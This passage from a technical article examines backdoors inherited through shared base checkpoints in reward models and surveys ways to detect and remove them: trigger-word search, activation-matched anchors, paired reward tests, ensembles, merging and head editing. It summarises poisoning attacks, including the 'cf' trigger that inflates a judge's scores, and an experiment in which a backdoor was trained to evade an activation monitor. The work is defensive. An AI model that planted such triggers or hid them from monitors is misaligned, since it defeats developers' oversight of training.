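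Sharing a lineage in this sense means more than sharing a base model. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. Poison in that base model could reach both, so even the mismatched pairs in this experiment would not have been independent. Because mixing tokenisers is complicated to implement, the study included only reward models that used the policy's tokeniser, and so did not test any from another family.

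Like Ahrabian and colleagues, Malik and colleagues got better reward models from instruction-tuned checkpoints than from base models. With the same preference data, the benchmark score rose from 64.9 to 72.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 68.2 to 73.3 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics, a reward model from the instruction-tuned Qwen 7B scored 71.6, while one from a Llama model ten times its size scored 69.9. A developer therefore has reason to choose a checkpoint that has been through more training stages, which gives an attacker more opportunities to plant a backdoor.

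### Reward models that work across families

Other results suggest that sharing a checkpoint is convenient but not necessary. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced POLAR, a reward model that scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer. They built POLAR from InternLM2.5, a Chinese model, and used it and several ordinary reward models to train four policies with PPO. The table shows each policy's average gain in points over 20 benchmarks, calculated here from the published scores.

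| Reward model | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-7B | +6.7 | +9.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B (Llama) | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B (Gemma) | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |

The two InternLM reward models helped the InternLM policy most, which fits the advice to use the same checkpoint for the reward model and the policy. But the Llama-based Skywork model improved the smaller Qwen policy slightly more than the Llama policy, and the Gemma-based Skywork model improved all four policies, none of which is from the Gemma family. POLAR's large gains are weaker evidence about ordinary reward models because POLAR receives a reference answer, which they lack.

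The two sets of experiments are hard to reconcile fully. The policies of Dou and colleagues had finished their instruction training, whereas Tulu 3 8B SFT was at an earlier stage and had more room to improve through preference training. The benchmarks also differed. A mismatch seems to reduce performance somewhat in some recipes, and a developer would have to measure the loss before deciding whether independence from a suspect checkpoint justified it.

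*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation based on reward variance, a measure of how widely a reward model's scores vary across the responses a given policy is likely to produce. If those responses all score about the same, the policy learns slowly, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time to raise the average reward by a fixed amount scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times longer, other things being equal.

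Because reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, no reward model has to be best for every policy. The researchers confirmed this with four public reward models and small policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. Which reward model produced the best policy depended on the starting policy. (They judged the results with another reward model in place of people, and did not test whether a shared lineage was the cause.)

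Combining several reward models adds little protection if all of them come from the poisoned checkpoint. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models differed more, and worked better in combination, when they came from separate pretraining runs than when only their fine-tuning differed. Even so, all the models in a group often rewarded the same hack. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also warns that judges built from related data and architectures can share the errors that a policy learns to exploit.

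### One reward model and several policies

When several developers use the same public reward model, a backdoor in it exposes all their policies, but not all of the policies will necessarily learn it. Razin and colleagues prove that different policies need different reward models, using an example much like a reward backdoor, in which a reward model gives one response a high score and all others the same low score. A policy that sometimes writes that response learns it quickly, while a policy that almost never writes it can take arbitrarily long to learn it.

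The table applies this to four imaginary policies trained with the same backdoored reward model. On triggered prompts, it scores an unwanted response 3 points above the alternatives. Each policy makes 16 attempts per prompt in one pass through its training set. The "useful groups" column gives the expected number of triggered groups in which the unwanted response appears at least once before training has changed the policy. (All figures are calculations made here.)

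| Policy | Triggered prompts expected | Starting chance of the response | Drift penalty λ | Useful groups | Share under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 11 | 80% |
| B | 76 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 11 | 4% |
| C | 76 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4% |
| D | 0.08 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 80% |

Only policy A is likely to develop a strong backdoor, and even 11 useful groups might not be enough in a real network. Policy B finds the response just as often, but its larger penalty keeps the response rare. Policy C seldom writes the response. Policy D would be as vulnerable as A if it encountered the trigger, but it almost certainly won't.

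Testing one policy therefore reveals little about the others. A developer who finds no backdoor in policy D has not shown that the reward model is clean. Another developer could use the same reward model with different prompts and get policy A. The outcomes may also be correlated. If many developers take their prompts from the same public dataset, a trigger phrase in that dataset exposes all their policies.

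A policy that learns the backdoor can also pass it on to later models. Malik and colleagues note that some developers retrain the reward model from the improved policy. If policy A's developer did this, the new reward model and the next policy would both start from a checkpoint with the backdoor, although the lineage was clean before the developer trained policy A with the poisoned reward model.

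## Detecting and removing an inherited trigger

A well-behaved policy is weak evidence that its reward model is clean, so a developer has to test the checkpoint or the reward model directly. This is hard mainly because the developer usually doesn't know the trigger. Nobody appears to have tried a detection or removal method on a reward model that inherited a planted trigger, so claims about how well these methods would work there are partly inference.

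### Searching a checkpoint for trigger words

Fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states, so a defender's record of what poisoned hidden states look like may no longer match the finished model. The trigger word stays the same, so *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searches the vocabulary for words that affect the hidden state as a trigger would.

The experiments used NeuBA and a similar attack by Shen and colleagues, both of which force the hidden state towards a preset vector. The table shows the cosine similarity between hidden states in BERT.

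| Texts compared | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Different texts, both without the trigger | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different texts, both with the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| The same text with and without the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |

In the clean model the trigger was just another word. In the backdoored one it wiped out nearly everything else the hidden state contained.

The search starts with eight random words, inserts them into ordinary texts and computes a loss that falls as the hidden states come closer to this pattern. It then estimates how the loss L would change if another word replaced the current one:

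estimated change = (e_new − e_current) · ∇L

Here e_new and e_current are the input vectors of the two words, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current word's vector. The search swaps in the word with the lowest value and repeats. It accepts a word as a trigger if a text with the word added has a cosine similarity below 0.4 with the original text, and different texts containing the word have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with each other.

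The search found at least one trigger in all but one of 436 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 15 clean ones. After five rounds, it had recovered 99% to 100% of single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of triggers that were whole words split into several tokens. Nearly half of the words it flagged in backdoored models were not planted triggers, although they affected the hidden state in much the same way.

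Most of the models were BERT and its relatives, but the same two thresholds also identified triggers with 95.3% accuracy on GPT-Neo, a decoder with 1.3 billion parameters. The bigger limitation for reward models is that the search relies on all triggered texts looking alike. A backdoor that makes a model write a shell command, or treat a harmful request as harmless, need not have this effect, so the search could easily miss it. The search also covers only single tokens and a list of 7,000 words, which leaves out file paths and most phrases.

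Once the search has found the triggers, the defender can retrain the checkpoint so that a text has the same hidden state with and without them, while keeping the hidden states of ordinary text close to their original values. On film reviews, this lowered the success rate of one version of Shen and colleagues' attack from 99.6% to 9.0%, against 8.0% for an unpoisoned model. Training the finished classifier to label triggered texts correctly worked about as well, at 10.2%. But when Zhao and colleagues plotted the hidden states after this second treatment, triggered and ordinary texts still formed separate groups. Retraining the checkpoint would help a reward model more, because it shrinks δ, the trigger's effect on the hidden state, while the second treatment leaves δ in place and depends on the head not responding to it.

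### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, assume much less about the backdoor. They take a clean model, the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations at every layer on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing and not its backdoor. The researchers then look for prompts on which the two models still differ, using the score

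s(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cos(h_anchor(x), h_suspect(x)))

The test used 518 groups of ten prompts each, which a language model wrote without being told of any backdoor. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and a group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above it. Neither group contained the trigger, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list could have guessed it.

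Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on eight backdoored models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Prompts containing the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. This result helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because the auditor would already need to know the string to write such a prompt. An arbitrary string also has no related topics that could lead the auditor to it, and the researchers do not expect their method to find one from general prompts alone.

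They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In one version, the trigger then worked on 48% of prompts instead of all of them, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. The researchers take this as a sign that hiding a backdoor weakens it. They may be right, but they tested only one backdoor, and an attacker could well settle for a trigger that works about half the time.

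The method uses activations rather than generated words, so a developer could probably apply it to a finished reward model by measuring the difference at the last token of the response. The choice of anchor is critical because an anchor from the same poisoned base would inherit the backdoor, and the difference on triggered text might never appear.

### Detection before the vocabulary layer goes

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme, which developed ways to find backdoors in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes large language models as an unsolved problem. Methods that look for statistical anomalies in the weights worked best on small models and were much less effective on large ones, where a backdoor leaves too faint a trace. Working backwards from a model to its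 trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, but there are too many possible text inputs for this to be practical on the largest models. The teams could weaken a backdoor they had found, but could not be certain that they had removed it.

The results of BAIT, a method from the programme, seem at odds with that verdict. BAIT won both contest rounds on large language models, one with a perfect score. It searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to write a fixed sentence, the first token of that sentence tends to bring out the rest even when the trigger is absent. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the continuation. Across 125 models, it averaged 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing, while adapted versions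 of older methods averaged 0.61.

The backdoors in those tests all had a fixed target text, which BAIT needs. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests in general has no such text to find. BAIT also requires next-token probabilities, so a developer has to run it on the checkpoint before replacing the output layer.

### A paired test on the finished reward model

Accuracy on an ordinary benchmark is almost useless for detecting a trigger, because a trigger that occurs in a share q of the test pairs can change the accuracy by at most q. If a benchmark has 2,000 pairs and the trigger occurs in one pair in 10,000, the benchmark has an 18% chance of containing it, and a single reversed pair would change the accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models likewise looked normal on text without the trigger.

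A developer can instead score the same text with and without a candidate string. If the string is in the response, the difference is simply its reward shift. For a string s in the prompt, what matters is how it changes the gap between response A and response B:

g(s) = [r(x with s, A) − r(x with s, B)] − [r(x, A) − r(x, B)]

The developer would repeat this over several dozen texts and look at the individual values as well as the average, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. The texts should include harmful requests, since a trigger that suppresses recognition of harm may have no effect on other texts. The developer would also try the string in several positions.

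Any inserted string will change the score a little, if only because it makes the text worse, so developers should compare each suspected trigger with control strings of similar length and rarity. Testing a long list will also produce some large shifts by chance. If a developer tests 100,000 harmless strings and their shifts follow a bell curve, the largest will be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, and a threshold of three standard deviations would flag about 135 of them.

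Testing reward models built from different bases helps explain a large shift. Reward models use different scales, so the developer should first divide each model's shifts by its typical score gap between chosen and rejected responses. The table gives the most natural interpretation of each result.

| Where the shift appears | Likely source |
|---|---|
| In reward models from one base, whatever their preference data | The base |
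| In reward models trained on one preference dataset, whatever their base | The preference data |
| In all the reward models | The string's ordinary meaning, or a source they all share |
| In a single reward model | Tampering with that model, or an accident of its training |

A shift that follows the base model doesn't prove that anyone planted it, as the model families' different scores for "love" and "freedom" show. Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data and that an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger.

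The test can only find a trigger that is on the list. The list can include every single token, since scoring a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens on 50 texts takes 6.4 million scores, which is feasible for a small reward model. Nobody can list all longer phrases, although part of a phrase sometimes works nearly as well as the whole, as "OpenAI" did in the experiments of Li and colleagues. A developer could also adapt the search from Patronus to look for the words that change the reward most. This search would probably return many words that people simply like or dislike, and the developer would have to use the comparison between bases to separate them from triggers.

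### Ensembles of reward models

Some developers combine the scores of several reward models, hoping that the errors of any one will not matter. *Helping or Herding?* remains the most careful study of how much this depends on whether the models come from the same pretrained checkpoint, although it did not involve backdoors. Researchers at Google pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, the researchers then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 per size.

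On familiar data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on pairs of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Summaries chosen by averaging five reward models from different pretraining runs beat the policy's ordinary output 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five from the same run and 85.3% for a typical single model.

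Reward models in the same ensemble still shared some errors. After reinforcement learning with the more diverse kind of ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data.

How a trigger would affect an ensemble depends on how many members inherited it and on how the developer combines their scores. The table assumes five members that would otherwise agree, with a shift of 4 points in each affected member. (These figures are calculations made here.)

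| Affected members | Shift in the mean | Shift in the median | Shift in the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, upwards | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Three, upwards | +2.4 | +4 | 0 |
| Five, upwards | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| One, downwards | −0.8 | 0 | −4 |

If all five reward models in the ensemble inherit the same shift in scores, no way of combining them helps. Taking the minimum score is the safest choice against a trigger that raises scores, but it means one bad model can give a good response a low combined score.

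The median and minimum make sense only if the members' scores are comparable. Because the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix a zero point, the researchers added a small penalty that kept the scores of each pair centred near zero. Someone combining public reward models would have to align their scores afterwards, for example by subtracting each model's average score over several responses to the same prompt.

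Separate pretraining runs are also not fully independent. All five T5 models took their text from the same web corpus, so an attacker who had planted documents in it might have affected all five, whereas a poisoned checkpoint would have affected only the models derived from it.

### Why merging leaves a poisoned base intact

Merging two models by averaging their weights produced one of the best results for removing a backdoor from an evaluator. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model into a generative judge that rates answers from 1 to 5. They put the token "cf" into some training answers and gave those answers the top score. They also trained a chatbot to include "cf" in everything it wrote.

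With 10% of the judge's data poisoned, the chatbot's average score over 80 prompts rose from 1.5 to 4.9, and 93.8% of its answers got top marks. Poisoning 1% was nearly as effective, although the paper gives two sets of figures for it. The main text reports a rise from 1.4 to 4.6, with top marks for 81.2% of answers, while the appendix reports a rise from 2.0 to 4.5, with top marks for 76.3%. The attacker in these runs chose the inputs, the labels and which examples to alter. An attacker who could not choose the examples reached an average of only 3.0 with 10% of the data poisoned.

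The researchers then averaged this judge with another poisoned one, which they had trained to compare pairs of answers. The merged model gave none of the chatbot's answers the top score, and its average score for them fell to 1.6. Merging helped much less when the model compared pairs. It still preferred the chatbot's answer 58.8% of the time, down from 95.0% but well above the 22.5% of an unpoisoned judge.

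Two other defences did worse on the rating task. After further fine-tuning on clean data, the model still gave top marks to 6.3% of answers, and other experiments have shown that a backdoor suppressed by fine-tuning can return. Filtering the input was close to useless because a filter that looks for words that make a text less predictable caught 93.8% of the texts with "cf" but also flagged 82.5% of those without it.

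Tong and colleagues call their strongest setting "weight poisoning" and compare it to downloading poisoned weights. But the attacker controlled the judge's own training data, and both judges started from the ordinary Mistral model, so the experiment did not test a backdoor already in the checkpoint.

For merging, that difference is decisive. Let θ₀ be the weights of the shared checkpoint, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes that training made to produce the two models. Their average is

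½(θ₀ + Δ₁) + ½(θ₀ + Δ₂) = θ₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

Averaging the parameters of two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, θ₀, halves each model's fine-tuning update (Δ₁ and Δ₂), along with any poison in it, but leaves poison in θ₀ at full strength. Poison in θ₀ also stays at full strength when the two models are weighted unequally, as long as the weights add up to 1.

Merging can even undo some progress. Suppose the poison in the checkpoint is a weight change P, and clean reward training happens to cancel 40% of it in the first model and none in the second. The first model is left with 0.6P and the second with P, so the average has 0.8P, which is worse than the first model alone. (A network's behaviour isn't linear in its weights, so the reward shift need not change in the same proportion.)

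Merging models can dilute an inherited backdoor only if at least one of them is free of it. The clean model could be the original of one that someone poisoned and republished, but a developer who knows which copy is clean can use that copy instead of merging.

### Editing the reward head

Once a developer knows the trigger, they can try to make the scalar head ignore it. Two methods for correcting ordinary biases show how. BiasReducer, the method of Liu and colleagues, reduces the head's weight along an attribute's direction C by an amount that λ sets:

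w′ = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C

At λ = 1, the new head gives no weight to C at all. (The published formula also has a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero.) Fein and colleagues leave the head alone and remove the direction from the hidden state. With a linear head this amounts to the same thing, because

w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h

where p is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1. The practical differences are in how each method finds the direction and chooses the strength.

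This edit can be applied to the trigger in the earlier example, where w = (0.6, −0.2, 0.1), δ = (2, 0, 4), and the reward shift was 1.6. Replacing C with δ and setting λ = 1 gives a new head of (0.44, −0.2, −0.22), and the shift becomes 0.88 − 0.88 = 0. On another text, where the trigger's effect is (3, 0, 4), the shift only falls from 2.2 to 0.44. The edit also changes the sign of the third weight, so a feature that used to raise the score of ordinary responses now lowers it.

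For ordinary biases, such side effects were small. Averaged over five reward models, BiasReducer raised accuracy on three bias tests by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Fein and colleagues cut the correlation between reward and length in an older model from 0.61 to 0.07. Applying their corrections for length, position and uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The strength of a correction still had to be chosen carefully. In one Skywork model, a full-strength correction raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but a correction 50% stronger reduced it to 0.01.

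Neither method can discover an unknown trigger. BiasReducer selects from attributes the developer defined in advance and learns their directions from ordinary preference data, so it has no variation to measure for a string that never occurs in those data. Fein and colleagues' method requires examples with and without the feature, which are easy to make for a known string by pasting it into copies of existing texts.

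Their method failed on a bias that was closely tied to a useful signal. They could not make the reward models agree less with a user's wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other trade-off. A trigger that suppresses recognition of harm could pose the same problem. Its direction probably overlaps with the one the reward model uses to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so removing that direction might disable the trigger but also weaken the model's safety judgements on all other text.

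### Starting again from a different base

A developer who suspects a checkpoint but can't find the trigger can keep the preference data and train a new reward model from another base. This is often practical. For example, Tong and colleagues trained each of their judges in about five hours on four GPUs. The table compares this remedy with the others, based on the experiments and derivations above.

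| Remedy | Does the developer need the trigger? | Poison in the checkpoint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More clean fine-tuning | No | May be dormant rather than gone | The backdoor can return |
| Retraining against triggers found by search | Yes | Weaker, at least for those triggers | The search misses some kinds of trigger |
| Merging reward models from the same base | No | Full strength | Good results on poisoned training data may mislead |
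| Editing the head | Yes | Full strength, but the head ignores some of it | Can damage related judgements |
| A different base | No | Left behind | The new base may have poison of its own |

The new base model must not share the old one's source of poison. Another fine-tuned version of the same base model could contain the same poison, and so could another company's model that was trained on the same planted web pages. If the trigger actually came from the preference data, the new reward model will learn it again. The policy may also perform somewhat worse with a reward model from outside its own lineage, as it did in some of the experiments on shared checkpoints. If the policy descends from the suspect checkpoint, replacing the reward model does not remove the policy's own backdoor.

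The old reward model is worth keeping to compare with its replacement, which is trained on the same data. When the two models give a response very different scores, the words in that response are good candidates for the paired test.
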